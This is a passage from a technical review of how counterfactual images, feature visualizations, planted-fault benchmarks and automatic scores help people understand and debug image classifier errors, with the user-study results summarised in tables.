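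Colin and colleagues suspect that maps fail here because they show "where" but not "what". A map can highlight an ear, for example, without showing whether its shape, size or color mattered. They tested this by comparing the regions highlighted in the two classes, using a standard measure of perceptual similarity. The more alike those regions looked, the less the maps helped. This result is a good reason to try feature visualizations on errors, but it isn't evidence that they work. The three scenarios also differ in many other ways, any of which could produce the same correlation.

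The procedure would also work for feature visualizations, and testing one method in one scenario costs about $50. Researchers could compare a group that studied accentuated images of foxes directly with the existing groups.

### Counterfactual images

The closest rival to feature accentuation for explaining errors is the visual counterfactual, the smallest realistic change to a photograph that alters the prediction. In words, a counterfactual explanation might be that a car wouldn't have mistaken a round red postbox for a red light if the postbox had been square. A basic method looks for the image $x$ that minimizes

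$$(p_f(y \mid x) - t)^2 + \lambda \lVert x - x_0 \rVert_1$$

where $x_0$ is the original photograph, $y$ is the new class, $t$ is the desired probability and the last term adds up the changes to the pixels. As with plain activation maximization, the result is often a change too small to see.

Recent methods use diffusion models to keep the changes visible and realistic. Augustin and colleagues reconstruct the photograph with Stable Diffusion and replace the old class name in its description with the new one. They then maximize $\log p_f(y \mid x) - d(x, x_0)$, where $d$ penalizes changes to the background but leaves the main object free to change. *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* (2025) uses an attribution map to choose which regions to edit before editing begins. This avoids the problem with accentuation's mask, which hides changes only after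 the optimization.

Feature accentuation can also produce counterfactuals by pushing a photograph toward a class that the network didn't predict. Its pictures of errors instead push the photograph toward the class that the network did predict. The network already classifies the barber shop as a truck, so making the curtain more truck-like doesn't change the prediction. A counterfactual would show what has to change before the network predicts "barber shop".

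Augustin and colleagues applied this idea to a CLIP classifier that labeled 14% of ImageNet's viaduct photographs as steel arch bridges. They edited misclassified photographs until CLIP classified them as viaducts. In one case, the probability of "viaduct" rose from 0.00 to 0.99. The edits mostly changed the shape of the arches, so the researchers concluded that CLIP distinguishes the two classes by arch shape and not by material. This explanation is specific enough to test on other bridges. But Stable Diffusion had already received the word "viaduct", so some of the new arches may reflect how Stable Diffusion depicts viaducts instead of how CLIP classifies them.

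A counterfactual can also correct an error without revealing its cause. The network's answer depends on the difference between two logits, so an edit can correct it by lowering the wrong class's logit or raising the right one's. Smoothing the curtain would lower the truck logit and show that the curtain caused the mistake. Adding a large barber's pole would raise the barber shop logit and produce the right answer, but the curtain would still contribute to the truck logit.

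People seem to prefer correcting a misclassified image by adding to it. In *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images*, Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues (2022) asked 42 students to edit 50 handwritten digits that a network had misclassified, so that the network would label them correctly. Five more students edited 30 misclassified doodles. Participants knew both the right label and the wrong one, and they added pixels more often than they erased them. For example, when the network had mistaken a helicopter for a mushroom, they drew rotor blades. This edit shows what the drawing lacked, but doesn't explain which parts of it had looked like a mushroom.

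The researchers compared these edits with the output of four counterfactual algorithms. People generally made larger changes than the algorithms that aim for small edits, even when asked for the smallest possible change. Their edited digits also resembled typical members of the correct class more closely, and the network's average confidence was 0.94 for these digits, compared with 0.33 to 0.66 for the algorithms' output.

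Each comparison used the average of all the participants' edits to an image. This average can't be farther from the original than the individual edits typically are, so averaging can't explain the finding that people make large changes. But averaging also removes individual quirks, and this may explain some of the resemblance to typical digits.

Delaney and colleagues treat the human edits as the standard that algorithms should meet. The edits are a good guide to the explanations people find natural, but not to why the network failed. A student who drew a perfect 5 over one that the network had misread would fix the error without knowing what caused it.

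User studies have produced little firm evidence that counterfactual images improve understanding. Delaney and colleagues review a 2019 experiment by Yash Goyal and colleagues, in which 26 people took part. Accuracy was 77.8% with counterfactual regions, which highlight what distinguishes one class from another, 74.3% with ordinary highlighted regions, and 71.1% with no explanation. With so few people, none of these differences was statistically significant.

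Research on tabular data suggests that image studies should test whether explanations still help people after they are removed. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) found that counterfactuals giving a range of values improved people's understanding compared with a control group, but mostly while people could see them, with limited transfer afterward. If the same is true of images, an accentuated curtain might help someone explain the error in the barber shop photograph but not in the next one.

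### Feeling that an error makes sense

Ratings are the easiest outcome to collect, but people can rate an explanation highly for reasons unrelated to the network. In the user study by Augustin and colleagues, participants rated 76.0% of the new counterfactuals as realistic, compared with 40.4% for an older diffusion method. They preferred the new ones in 59.5% of comparisons and the older ones in 18.1%. Participants were asked about realism, the features of the new class and whether the edit changed mainly the object, but not about why a classifier had made a mistake.

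People also don't necessarily prefer the smallest change. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) reports a pilot study in which 20 crowd workers preferred the closest counterfactual in only 63.81% of cases. The follow-up study concerned credit applications, where some changes take more effort than others, so the figure may not apply to photographs. The result still shows that a distance chosen by the designer can't substitute for people's preferences.

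Cai and colleagues studied how people feel about classification errors. In their experiment, 1,150 participants drew common objects for a classifier to recognize. When it failed, some participants saw other people's drawings of the intended object, such as avocados if they had tried to draw one. This raised their ratings of how well they understood the system. Seeing similar drawings from other classes, such as pears, did not raise these ratings. Explanations made no difference when the classifier was right.

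These results concern how well people thought they understood the classifier, and people can be wrong about that. In a study of a simulated app that advised people with diabetes about insulin, counterfactual explanations didn't improve participants' predictions, and people followed the app's advice even when it was incorrect. Similarly, someone who sees a convincing picture of the curtain may accept it too quickly and never check the striped pole.

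## Do visualizations help people find systematic faults?

Explaining the barber shop error doesn't show whether it was an isolated mistake. If the network also classifies theater curtains and pleated awnings as trucks, these errors share a cause, and new training photographs might fix them all. Visualizing the truck logit should be more useful for finding such systematic faults than for explaining a single misclassified photograph, because the visualization shows what the network has learned about trucks in general.

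It is hard to test whether people have found such a cause, since nobody knows for certain why a network makes its natural errors. Researchers solve this problem by training a fault into the network, hiding it from the people who will look at the visualizations, and counting how many of them find it.

### Twelve planted faults

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted 12 faults in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Each fault makes the network answer with one particular wrong class when a trigger appears in the image. (Security researchers call such faults trojans.) There are four triggers of each kind:

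- patches, which are small pictures pasted into a photograph, such as a smiley that makes the network answer "bullfrog"
- styles, which change the texture of the whole photograph, such as wood grain
- objects that occur naturally in a photograph, such as a fork that makes the network answer "cicada"

On validation images, the patches and styles produced the wrong answer 82% to 100% of the time, and the objects only 31% to 43%.

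The benchmark compared nine ways of synthesizing images from the network. Four were feature visualizations, either of the wrong class's logit or of ten neurons in the next-to-last layer that strongly raise that logit. These four methods optimized either Fourier coefficients or a CPPN, a small network that computes a color for each pixel position.

The other five methods look for features that make the network give the wrong class when they appear in unrelated photographs. TABOR and adversarial patches optimize such a feature directly. RFLA-Perturb changes the internal activations of an image generator, and RFLA-Gen retrains the generator. SNAFUE replaces synthesized patches with real pictures that cause similar activations.

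For each fault, 100 people saw ten images from one method and picked which of eight options the images resembled. Each method had its own 100 people, and another 100 saw the images from all nine methods together. Guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the four faults of each kind.

| Method | Patches | Styles | Objects | All 12 faults |
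|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier, class logit | 12 | 13 | 11 | 12 |
| Fourier, inner neurons | 11 | 18 | 7 | 12 |
| CPPN, class logit | 62 | 6 | 45 | 37 |
| CPPN, inner neurons | 29 | 10 | 33 | 24 |
| TABOR | 20 | 27 | 9 | 18 |
| Adversarial patch | 48 | 18 | 25 | 30 |
| RFLA-Perturb | 51 | 12 | 80 | 47 |
| RFLA-Gen | 42 | 13 | 71 | 42 |
| SNAFUE | 29 | 10 | 77 | 39 |
| All nine together | 58 | 8 | 81 | 49 |

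Success on this test is better evidence about the network than success on an ordinary recognition test. A perfect picture of a bullfrog doesn't count as a success, because people have to see the smiley. An image prior learned from photographs can make a smiley look nicer, but it contains no information linking smileys to bullfrogs, since that link exists only in the altered network.

The standard Fourier recipe did no better than guessing. Visualizing the same logits with a CPPN raised accuracy to 37%, and from 12% to 97% for the smiley. The way a method represents the image can therefore make a very large difference, and the failure of the Fourier images doesn't show that activation maximization fails in general.

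A low score doesn't prove that a visualization is wrong. The altered bullfrog logit still responds to frogs, so an image of a frog would be accurate but useless for this test. The attack methods have an advantage because they search for something that overrides the rest of a photograph, as the planted patches and objects do.

In Casper and colleagues' view, no method revealed the style faults. TABOR beat guessing on three of the four, with 28%, 32% and 45% correct answers, but that is too unreliable for debugging. People who saw all the images together were right about styles only 7.5% of the time, about three standard errors below guessing, so the images apparently misled them.

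Success also varied unpredictably between similar methods. For the fork, 98% of people were right with RFLA-Perturb and 1% with RFLA-Gen. If people had seen only the most helpful method for each fault, their accuracy would have averaged 72%. Casper and colleagues recommend using several tools together, but people who saw the combined images averaged only 49%, which isn't significantly better than the 47% for RFLA-Perturb alone. People evidently had trouble knowing which of the conflicting images to trust.

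### Attribution maps on planted patches

Attribution methods had an easier task because they started with photographs that already contained the trigger. Casper and colleagues made maps with 16 of these methods and correlated each map with a mask of the patch's true location. Only occlusion, which covers one region after another and records how the output changes, consistently beat a simple edge detector. They conclude that synthesis methods accomplish more while starting with less information.

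That comparison is uneven, because nobody tested whether people could find the patch from the maps. Correlation with the mask is also a harsh measure. If a patch covers a share $p$ of the image and a map highlights only a share $q$ of the patch, the correlation is

$$\sqrt{\frac{q(1-p)}{1-qp}}$$

The training patches covered 8% of the image. A map that highlighted a tenth of such a patch and nothing else would score only 0.30, yet it would show an engineer where the smiley is.

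### The competition

*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes a follow-up contest to beat the 49%. Entrants supplied ten images or captions for each fault, and 100 people answered the same kind of multiple-choice questions. The contest also had four secret faults, which entrants could identify by any method.

Yun and colleagues won the main contest with an improved version of RFLA-Gen. Moore and colleagues optimized a patch, described it in words with CLIP, and redrew it with a diffusion model. Nicolson submitted words instead of images, and Tagade and Rumbelow submitted a version of their prototypes. The ranking comes from the organizers' page, MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes*.

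| Entry | Place in the main contest | Secret faults found |
|---|---|---|
| Yun and colleagues | 1 (new record) | 4 of 4 |
| Moore and colleagues | 2 | 3 of 4 |
| Nicolson | 3 | 4 of 4 |
| Tagade and Rumbelow | 4 | 3 of 4 |

A fifth entrant, Nguyen, used SNAFUE and found one secret fault.

Identifying the secret faults is the more impressive result, because entrants had no list of options and nobody would name a carrot as the trigger for "drum" by luck. But the entrants were specialists who knew that a fault existed, and they could investigate the network as well as look at images.

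Nicolson's method, TextCAVs, shows how well words can compete with pictures. It trains a linear layer to convert CLIP's vector for a word into a direction $v$ in the network's activation space. The sensitivity of class $u$ to that word is

$$S_u = \nabla_a f_u(a) \cdot v$$

where $a$ stands for the activations. The method computes this sensitivity for many words, does the same for an ordinary ImageNet network, and lists the words with the largest difference. For "drum", "carrot" stands out because only the altered network responds to it in that way.

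Yun and colleagues also compared the altered network with a clean one when choosing their patches. The two entries that found every secret fault therefore had help that an engineer looking for a natural fault wouldn't have, because there is no clean copy of a network that learned to mistake curtains for trucks from its original training data.

Tagade and Rumbelow came last in the contest, even though their original prototypes had beaten photographs on path similarity. This is some evidence against relying on that measure, but it is only one result, and they had changed the objective for the contest. They also suggest that showing planted faults reliably would take larger batches and careful tuning.

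### Grouping natural failures by feature

Singla, Nushi and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction*, started with natural errors. Their method, Barlow, works as follows:

1. Collect all the photographs of one class, or all those that the network assigned to it.
2. Run them through a separate robust ResNet-50 and record the features in its next-to-last layer.
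3. Keep the 20 features that carry the most information about whether the original network was wrong.
4. Fit a shallow decision tree that predicts errors from those features.
5. Report the branches that have a high error rate and contain a substantial share of the errors.

For purses, an ordinary ResNet-50 was wrong on 30.9% of photographs. The tree separated out those with a low value for a feature that seems to detect buckles. In that group, the error rate was 41.8%, and the group contained 64.1% of all the errors. Its share of the purse photographs was therefore

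$$\frac{0.641 \times 0.309}{0.418} \approx 47\%$$

The remaining 53% had an error rate of about 21%, so the network failed twice as often when the buckle feature was weak. Other groups included monasteries without greenery and Rhodesian ridgebacks without a dog collar.

Barlow explains what a feature represents by showing the photographs that activate it most, heat maps of those photographs, and "feature attacks". A feature attack changes one of the photographs to activate the feature more strongly. In one example, the heat maps highlighted a monkey's body, tail and face in different photographs, while the feature attacks amplified its limbs and tail.

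Singla and colleagues tested whether people understand these displays by collecting 5,971 answers from 312 crowd workers about 1,200 feature visualizations. For more than 800 features, average ratings for both ease of description and confidence were above the scale's midpoint. When asked which views were most useful, workers chose the heat maps in 43% of answers, the feature attacks in 18%, both in 32% and neither in 7%.

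The preference for heat maps fits the idea that people find it easier to look at a marked photograph than to interpret a synthesized image. But the study measured only what workers found useful. It couldn't check whether their descriptions of natural features were right, because nobody knew the correct descriptions.

In a separate study, 14 machine learning practitioners at Microsoft each spent an hour examining two groups of failures made by the robust network. All of them could describe the features of at least one group, and ten could describe both. They suspected that a "seat belt" feature was really detecting hair. They most often proposed collecting more data.

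These sessions were closer to real debugging than a multiple-choice test is, but they had no comparison group that looked only at the misclassified photographs, and nobody carried out the proposed repairs. The researchers also picked each participant's first group from those whose features crowd workers had found easy to describe, which probably made the method look easier to use.

Barlow's groups also show only a correlation between features and errors, as Singla and colleagues acknowledge. Purses without buckles may more often be soft, dark or photographed from behind, and any of these could cause the errors. When the feature comes from a different network, even a perfect description of it doesn't show that the network being studied uses it. Covering the buckle in photographs that the network classifies correctly would be a better test.

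### Competing with a sorted grid

Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) added the missing comparison in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* They created pictures of two imaginary animals, Peeky and Stretchy, which differ in the position of their legs. The animals' color and the shape of their blocks also correlated with the class, while the background and posture did not. Participants had to decide which of these five attributes mattered to the network.

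The baseline was a grid of 50 pictures sorted by the network's output, from "very certain Peeky" to "very certain Stretchy". Another group saw concepts, which were sets of pictures with highlighted regions that the network represents similarly. A third group saw counterfactuals from an invertible network, which can convert its features exactly back into an image. Its logit is $w \cdot \varphi(x) + b$, and each counterfactual is

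$$\tilde{x} = \varphi^{-1}(\varphi(x) + \alpha w)$$

where $\varphi(x)$ are the features and $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. Since $w$ is the direction that raises the logit fastest in feature space, this is close to feature accentuation, but without an added penalty or prior.

The researchers recruited 240 people and kept 192 after checking their written answers. The table shows the percentage who judged each attribute correctly; random guessing would give 50%.

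| Attribute | Relevant? | Sorted grid | Counterfactuals | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position | yes | 85.9 | 100.0 | 45.8 |
| Color | yes | 59.2 | 82.3 | 32.2 |
| Block shape | yes | 93.0 | 90.3 | 32.2 |
| Background | no | 95.8 | 79.0 | 18.6 |
| Posture | no | 70.4 | 71.0 | 32.2 |
| Average | | 80.8 | 84.5 | 32.2 |

Counterfactuals did not significantly outperform the grid overall. They made the color bias much easier to find, but they also led more people to wrongly identify the background as a factor. The background changed slightly in the images as the logit rose, and 12 people took this as a sign that it mattered. Synthesized images can cause this mistake because viewers can't easily tell an important change from an incidental one.

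Whether the background should count as irrelevant is debatable, however. Changing the background alone flipped the network's prediction in 2.6% of cases, compared with 3.9% for block shape. The study counted shape as relevant but not the background, because only shape pushed the logit in a consistent direction. People who called the background relevant were wrong by the study's definition but had noticed something that could affect an individual prediction.

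Many people who missed the color bias expected every picture to fit the rule, so they dismissed color after seeing a few blue Stretchies. Telling people that a bias is only a tendency might correct this misunderstanding, but better images may not. Sixt and colleagues estimate that comparing one new method with the grid would cost about £1,400, so testing feature accentuation this way is affordable.

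### Looking at the errors themselves

The planted-fault benchmark had no group that looked only at the photographs the network got wrong, which might have been enough to find the object faults. Casper and colleagues relabeled about one in 1,500 training images for each object. If forks are equally common among ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs, about 33 contain one, and the network would label roughly ten of those as cicadas. That set has only 50 real cicadas, so someone looking through the images labeled as cicadas would quickly notice the forks.

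Ordinary photographs don't contain the planted smiley or the synthetic wood-grain style, so this approach would miss those faults. Synthesis should be most valuable for such faults, because it doesn't need an example of the trigger. In the benchmark, it worked fairly well for patches and hardly at all for styles.

Grouping errors is risky because people can invent a convincing description for almost any collection of photographs. *Slice discovery* algorithms group errors automatically. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023) asked people to describe these groups and checked whether their hypotheses about where the model does worse were correct. According to the paper, most earlier human evaluations had not validated the descriptions. Studies of visualizations would be stronger if they also checked people's hypotheses.

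### Systems that name a bias

Recent systems use language models for much of this work. DEXTER, Carnemolla and colleagues' method for optimizing the words of an image prompt, can also caption 50 of its images and turn the captions into a written report on the classifier's biases.

The most relevant comparison is between two methods for repairing a classifier. DEXTER's words helped identify groups that the classifier handled badly, and the researchers retrained the classifier to do better on the worst group. The other method gets its words from captions of misclassified photographs. The table gives accuracy on the worst group for CelebA, where few blond people are men, and for Waterbirds, where most birds appear against a typical background.

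| Source of the groups | CelebA | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 47.7% | 62.6% |
| Captions of misclassified photographs | 90.4% | 90.7% |
| DEXTER's words | 91.3% | 90.5% |
| Correct group labels | 90.0% | 89.9% |

Synthesized images and real errors were about equally useful here. DEXTER found its words without the training photographs, which could matter if the data are private, but the repair still used those photographs. Both biases are also easy to name, which suits a method based on words.

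The researchers also planted a gender bias in a classifier that separates people in their twenties from people in their fifties. Participants rated the reports on the biased classifier 4.1 to 4.2 out of 5. But they knew about the bias before they read the reports, so the ratings don't show that anyone would have discovered it from the reports.

*Explaining in Diffusion* (2024) uses a vision-language model to compile a hierarchy of attributes, then uses a diffusion model to explain classifiers of faces, buildings and retinal scans in terms of those attributes. The hierarchy makes the search systematic, but the search could miss attributes that the hierarchy leaves out.

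Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, let a language model revise its own hypotheses about what a vision model relies on. Their agent generates and edits images, measures the vision model's response, and forms a hypothesis. It then tests the hypothesis on new images with and without the suspected attribute. If the vision model's scores don't differ enough, the agent tries again, usually reaching an answer within two to four rounds.

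To test the agent, they built 130 models with planted dependencies of 18 types. Each model combines an object detector with a second detector that lowers the score when a chosen attribute is missing. The agent did better with this self-checking than without it. On ordinary models, it found that CLIP recognizes teachers partly by their classrooms and that the YOLOv8 object detector uses crosswalks to detect pedestrians.

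This procedure is more demanding than showing someone a visualization and accepting the first explanation. The final test can still mislead if classroom images also contain more children or different clothing. The planted dependencies are also tidier than natural ones, because a separate detector outside the recognition network adds each of them.

### From planted faults to natural ones

Casper and colleagues warn that planted faults may be easier to find because training creates an unusually strong link between trigger and answer. They also chose triggers that most people would recognize. Natural features can be messier, and some of the Microsoft practitioners struggled with ones that combined two things, such as sky and wires.

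Most planted triggers are unrelated to the class they produce, so a fork in an image for "cicada" immediately looks suspicious, while water in an image for "boat" doesn't. Several competition methods also penalized images for resembling the target class, which helps reveal a fork but could hide a natural shortcut that usually appears alongside the class.

The benchmark also didn't test participants on classes without faults. They had to choose one of eight triggers, each for a real fault, so the scores don't measure false alarms. An engineer inspecting 1,000 classes could waste weeks on convincing patterns that cause no errors.

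There is some direct evidence that synthesis can find faults nobody planted. In a separate experiment, SNAFUE looked for nine known cases in which pasting one real picture into another changes an ImageNet classifier's answer. It synthesized patches, searched 265,457 real pictures for ones that caused similar activations, and tested the best candidates in photographs. For each of the nine cases, it found pictures that worked, most of them similar to the known ones. It also found that pasted cats could make the network mistake photocopiers for printers.

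SNAFUE tests each candidate on the network, so it doesn't depend on a person's interpretation of the synthesized image. But the test uses pasted pictures, which can show uncommon scenes, such as a cat on a photocopier. To show that curtains cause errors in practice, an engineer would also need ordinary photographs of shops with and without curtains.

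## Can automatic scores replace tests with people?

The nine-network study by Zimmermann and colleagues cost at least $12,000 to test 767 units, or about $16 per unit. At that price, testing all 70 million units in 835 networks would cost over a billion dollars. People who develop visualization methods have a smaller version of this problem, because they would need another group of participants to test every new penalty or random transformation. They would like a computer-calculated score that predicts how well people would do on the test.

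Simple properties of a unit don't seem to work as automatic scores for how well people understand it. The nine-network study tested two, the local contrast of a unit's activation maps and how rarely the unit activates, and neither had a meaningful relation to people's understanding of the unit. The study released its human answers partly so that others could look for an automatic measure.

### The machine interpretability score

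Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, had a computer do the forced-choice task. Their machine interpretability score works as follows:

1. Take nine images that strongly activate the unit ($E^+$), nine that barely activate it ($E^-$), and two query images, one with a high response ($q^+$) and one with a low response ($q^-$).
2. Measure how similar each query is to each reference with DreamSim, a model that compares the features of two images by cosine similarity. Its developers fine-tuned it on people's judgments of which images look alike.
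3. Average these values to get $s(q,E)$, the similarity of a query to a set of references.
4. Compute how much better the right matching fits than the wrong one:

$$m = \big[s(q^+,E^+) - s(q^+,E^-)\big] - \big[s(q^-,E^+) - s(q^-,E^-)\big]$$

5. Convert $m$ into a probability of choosing correctly, $p = \sigma(\alpha m)$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$.
6. Average $p$ over 20 tasks with different queries.

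The only free parameter is $\alpha$, which the researchers set to 0.16 using 5% of the units with human answers. The printed formula can't be quite right, because cosine similarities lie between −1 and 1, so $m$ is at most 4 and $p$ at most about 0.65, yet the paper reports scores of 0.99. Presumably the code divides by 0.16 instead of multiplying. In that case, if $q^+$ has similarities of 0.50 and 0.30 to the two sets and $q^-$ has 0.35 and 0.40, then $m = 0.25$ and $p \approx 0.83$.

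The researchers compared the score with the human answers from the nine-network study, using photographs as references. They also replaced DreamSim with two older similarity models. The table gives Pearson correlations.

| Similarity model | Over single units | Over network averages |
|---|---|---|
| LPIPS | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| DISTS | 0.70 | 0.99 |
| DreamSim | 0.80 | 0.98 |

Only about 30 people judged each unit, so the human ratings are noisy, and the researchers estimate that even a perfect automatic score would reach a correlation of only about 0.82 with them. DreamSim's 0.80 is close to that limit. The last column is much less informative than it looks, because a similarity model that predicts single units poorly does just as well on network averages.

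They also tested the score on units of GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 that nobody had judged. They picked the 42 highest-scoring and 42 lowest-scoring units in each network and recruited 236 people to judge them. As predicted, people did best on the high-scoring units and worst on the low-scoring ones, with randomly chosen units in between. The correlation between the score and people's performance on the new units was 0.85, though choosing extremes tends to raise a correlation.

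DreamSim's success also raises a doubt about the human task, because DreamSim compares whole images and cannot identify which feature a unit detects. If overall resemblance predicts people's accuracy almost as well as the noise allows, people may often be matching scenes too. The agreement doesn't prove this, but it makes the forced-choice results weaker evidence that anyone understood a unit.

Scoring every unit in a network takes less than an hour on average with one graphics processor, so Zimmermann and colleagues applied the score to all 835 networks. The networks' average scores ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91. Networks that classified ImageNet more accurately tended to have lower scores, with a correlation of about −0.5. Deeper and wider layers tended to score higher. In a ResNet-50 trained from scratch, the score jumped to about 0.93 after one pass through the training data, then declined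 as accuracy improved. The researchers suspect that the network first learns simple detectors for colors and shapes, then replaces them with more complex ones.

GoogLeNet had the highest average. Most human studies of feature visualization have used this network, under the name InceptionV1, so their results may be somewhat better than people would achieve with other networks.

### Photographs as references, or synthesized images?

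Nearly all of this validation used dataset examples. An appendix repeats one comparison with synthesized images, without adjusting any settings, and reports a Pearson correlation of 0.95 between the machine's and people's averages for each network. That is encouraging, but even LPIPS achieved this kind of correlation with photographs. The appendix doesn't give a correlation over single units or test whether the score distinguishes better synthesis methods from worse ones.

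DreamSim may be unreliable on that last task. The query images are photographs, so it will favor references that look like photographs. A method like VITAL, which imitates real image patches, could therefore get a high score even if another method explained the unit better. The score would then have the same weakness as class similarity.

### Scores for attribution maps

Automatic scores have a longer history in research on attribution maps. In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) compared three of these scores with how people performed. They showed 320 laypeople images with the label and confidence that a ResNet-34 had given each one, and asked whether the label was right. Some participants also saw an explanation. The table shows average accuracy in percent over a mixture of ordinary and adversarial images.

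| Explanation | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4 | 61.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6 | 60.6 |
| Extremal perturbation | 73.9 | 56.7 |
| Map of the most noticeable object | 72.1 | 61.7 |
| Three similar training photographs | 76.1 | 57.2 |

Extremal perturbation searches for the pixels that most support the predicted class. A separate model produces the map of the most noticeable object without using the classifier, yet people did about as well with that map as with Grad-CAM.

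All three automatic scores measure how well a map agrees with a box that people drew around the object. The pointing game checks whether the map's brightest point falls inside the box. Intersection over union (IoU) divides the area the map and box share by the total area they cover together. The localization score checks whether a box around the highlighted region has an IoU above 0.5 with the human-drawn box.

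Nguyen and colleagues correlated these scores with people's accuracy over 150 correctly classified images. For Grad-CAM on ImageNet, the correlations were 0.21 for the pointing game, 0.22 for IoU and 0.15 for localization. For Grad-CAM on dogs, and for extremal perturbation on both sets of images, the correlations were between −0.12 and 0.07.

Part of the weakness is probably noise. The participants gave about 4,800 answers for 450 images and five conditions, or roughly two answers per image and condition. Suppose that the true accuracy averages 80% and varies between images with a standard deviation of 15 points. Even a perfect score would then correlate with the observed accuracy at only

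$$\sqrt{\frac{0.15^2}{0.15^2 + (0.8 \times 0.2 - 0.15^2)/2}} \approx 0.50$$

A correlation of 0.22 is less bad relative to that ceiling, but the values near zero are still poor. The comparison was also between images within one method at a time, so we can't tell from it whether we could use the scores to choose the right method.

Colin and colleagues plotted the usefulness of six attribution methods in three scenarios against the methods' Deletion scores. To compute the Deletion score, they removed the pixels that a method's map ranks as most important and recorded how quickly the class score fell. A fast fall suggests that the map found pixels the network relies on. They describe the relation between usefulness and Deletion score as weak and perhaps negative, without giving a coefficient. Some of the least useful methods for the huskies and the leaves were among the best on Deletion. The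 plot has only 18 points, and the six for foxes add little information because no method helped there, so the negative trend could easily be chance. The result still counts against choosing a method by its Deletion score.

They also measured each map's complexity by how well it compressed as a JPEG file. Simpler maps were clearly more useful for the huskies, but the results for leaves were inconclusive.

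One score may not be able to predict usefulness on every task, because the methods that help people most vary from task to task. In Colin and colleagues' published results, the correlation between the six methods' usefulness for huskies and for leaves is only about 0.18. In the 2021 study, similar photographs gave the highest accuracy on ImageNet and nearly the lowest on dog breeds. An automatic score therefore has to match results from people on the specific task for which it replaces them. Success at predicting what activates a unit wouldn't show that a score can be used to evaluate explanations of errors.

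### Vision-language models as participants and judges

A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, can follow the same instructions as a human participant. It can also name what an image shows, which DreamSim can't. Recent studies use such models to predict what a network will do or to grade explanations.

*Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) uses the first approach. GPT-5.4 looks at the images that most activate a neuron, describes what they have in common, and then predicts how the neuron will behave on other images. Across five samples of 100 neurons from a vision transformer, it was right 79% of the time. This shows that GPT-5.4 can extract real information from dataset examples. But the correct answers came from the neurons' activations, so the test doesn't measure whether people would find the same neurons easy or hard.

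Studies of automatic graders compare their scores with people's. In *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone* (2026), human annotators and a model scored explanations of image classifications in 192 trials. Their agreement, with partial credit for near misses, ranged from 0.77 to 0.81 across four sets of images. Agreement was weaker, with a rank correlation of 0.64, on whether an explanation distinguishes one class from another, which an explanation of a misclassification must do.

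*CBX-Bench* (2026) uses a council of models to grade classifiers that base their answers on named concepts. The researchers collected 900 human comparisons between pairs of explanations and chose the council that agreed with them best. This is a sensible way to choose, but the council's score on those comparisons will somewhat overstate its agreement with people, so it needs to be checked against new human answers.

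Models can also be too generous as judges. *LatentLens* (2026) reports that, during development, a GPT-5 judge of words assigned to image regions was less reliable when it saw whole sentences, because it sometimes found associations where none might exist. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) found that adding a plausible explanation to an answer about an image raised the ratings from six open-source judges, by roughly 8 to 14 points even when the judges reasoned step by step first. The paper treats higher ratings for incorrect answers as a sign of unreliable judgment. Such a judge would be a poor choice for the barber shop example, because a convincing story about the curtain could get a high rating even if it were wrong.

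Simulated participants can take another shortcut, which *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) describes as bypassing the explanation. If we ask a capable model whether a network will label a photograph "truck", it can look for a truck and ignore the visualization, so its accuracy would be high with any visualization or none. Researchers can check for this by running the model without a visualization and with one from the wrong unit. If it does as well in either case, its accuracy can't be used to judge the visualization.

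A model could also make the opposite error by using patterns that people can't see. Static that transfers between networks might be highly informative to a vision-language model but meaningless to a person. The comparisons between model judges and people used explanations made of words or concepts, so they don't show how models would handle the strange textures in synthesized images.

### A high correlation with the wrong ranking

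Someone choosing between visualization methods needs a score that puts the methods in the right order. A high correlation over units doesn't guarantee this. Suppose that people and an automatic score each evaluate three methods on the same hard, medium and easy unit, with these percentages:

| Method | People, by unit | People, average | Score, by unit | Score, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 65, 80, 95 | 80 | 55, 70, 85 | 70 |
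| B | 60, 75, 90 | 75 | 60, 75, 90 | 75 |
| C | 55, 70, 85 | 70 | 65, 80, 95 | 80 |

People rank the methods A, B, C, and the score ranks them C, B, A. Yet within each method the correlation is a perfect 1, and over all nine pairs of numbers it is

$$r = \frac{V_u - V_m}{V_u + V_m} = \frac{150 - 16.7}{150 + 16.7} = 0.80$$

where $V_u$ is the variance between units and $V_m$ the variance between methods. This happens to equal the machine interpretability score's correlation over single units. Units differ so much in difficulty that a score can track difficulty well and still get every comparison between methods backward. Method C might be one that copies the look of photographs.

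The remedy is to compare the score's ranking of methods directly with people's ranking, using methods that played no part in designing or tuning the score. Three methods aren't enough, since a random ranking of three would match people's one time in six. With five, the chance falls to one in 120. The differences between methods in the human results also have to be larger than chance would produce, or the score will be compared with noise. Fresz, Lörcher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, add a requirement from psychological testing, which is to check that the score itself is reliable. If a score ranks the methods differently on two random halves of the same images, it can't match people's ranking on both.

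The planted-fault benchmark would be a good place to start because it has human answers for nine synthesis methods. A vision-language model could answer the same eight-option questions. But the faults have been public since 2023, and a recent model may have learned in training that the smiley goes with "bullfrog", so a fair test would need new faults.

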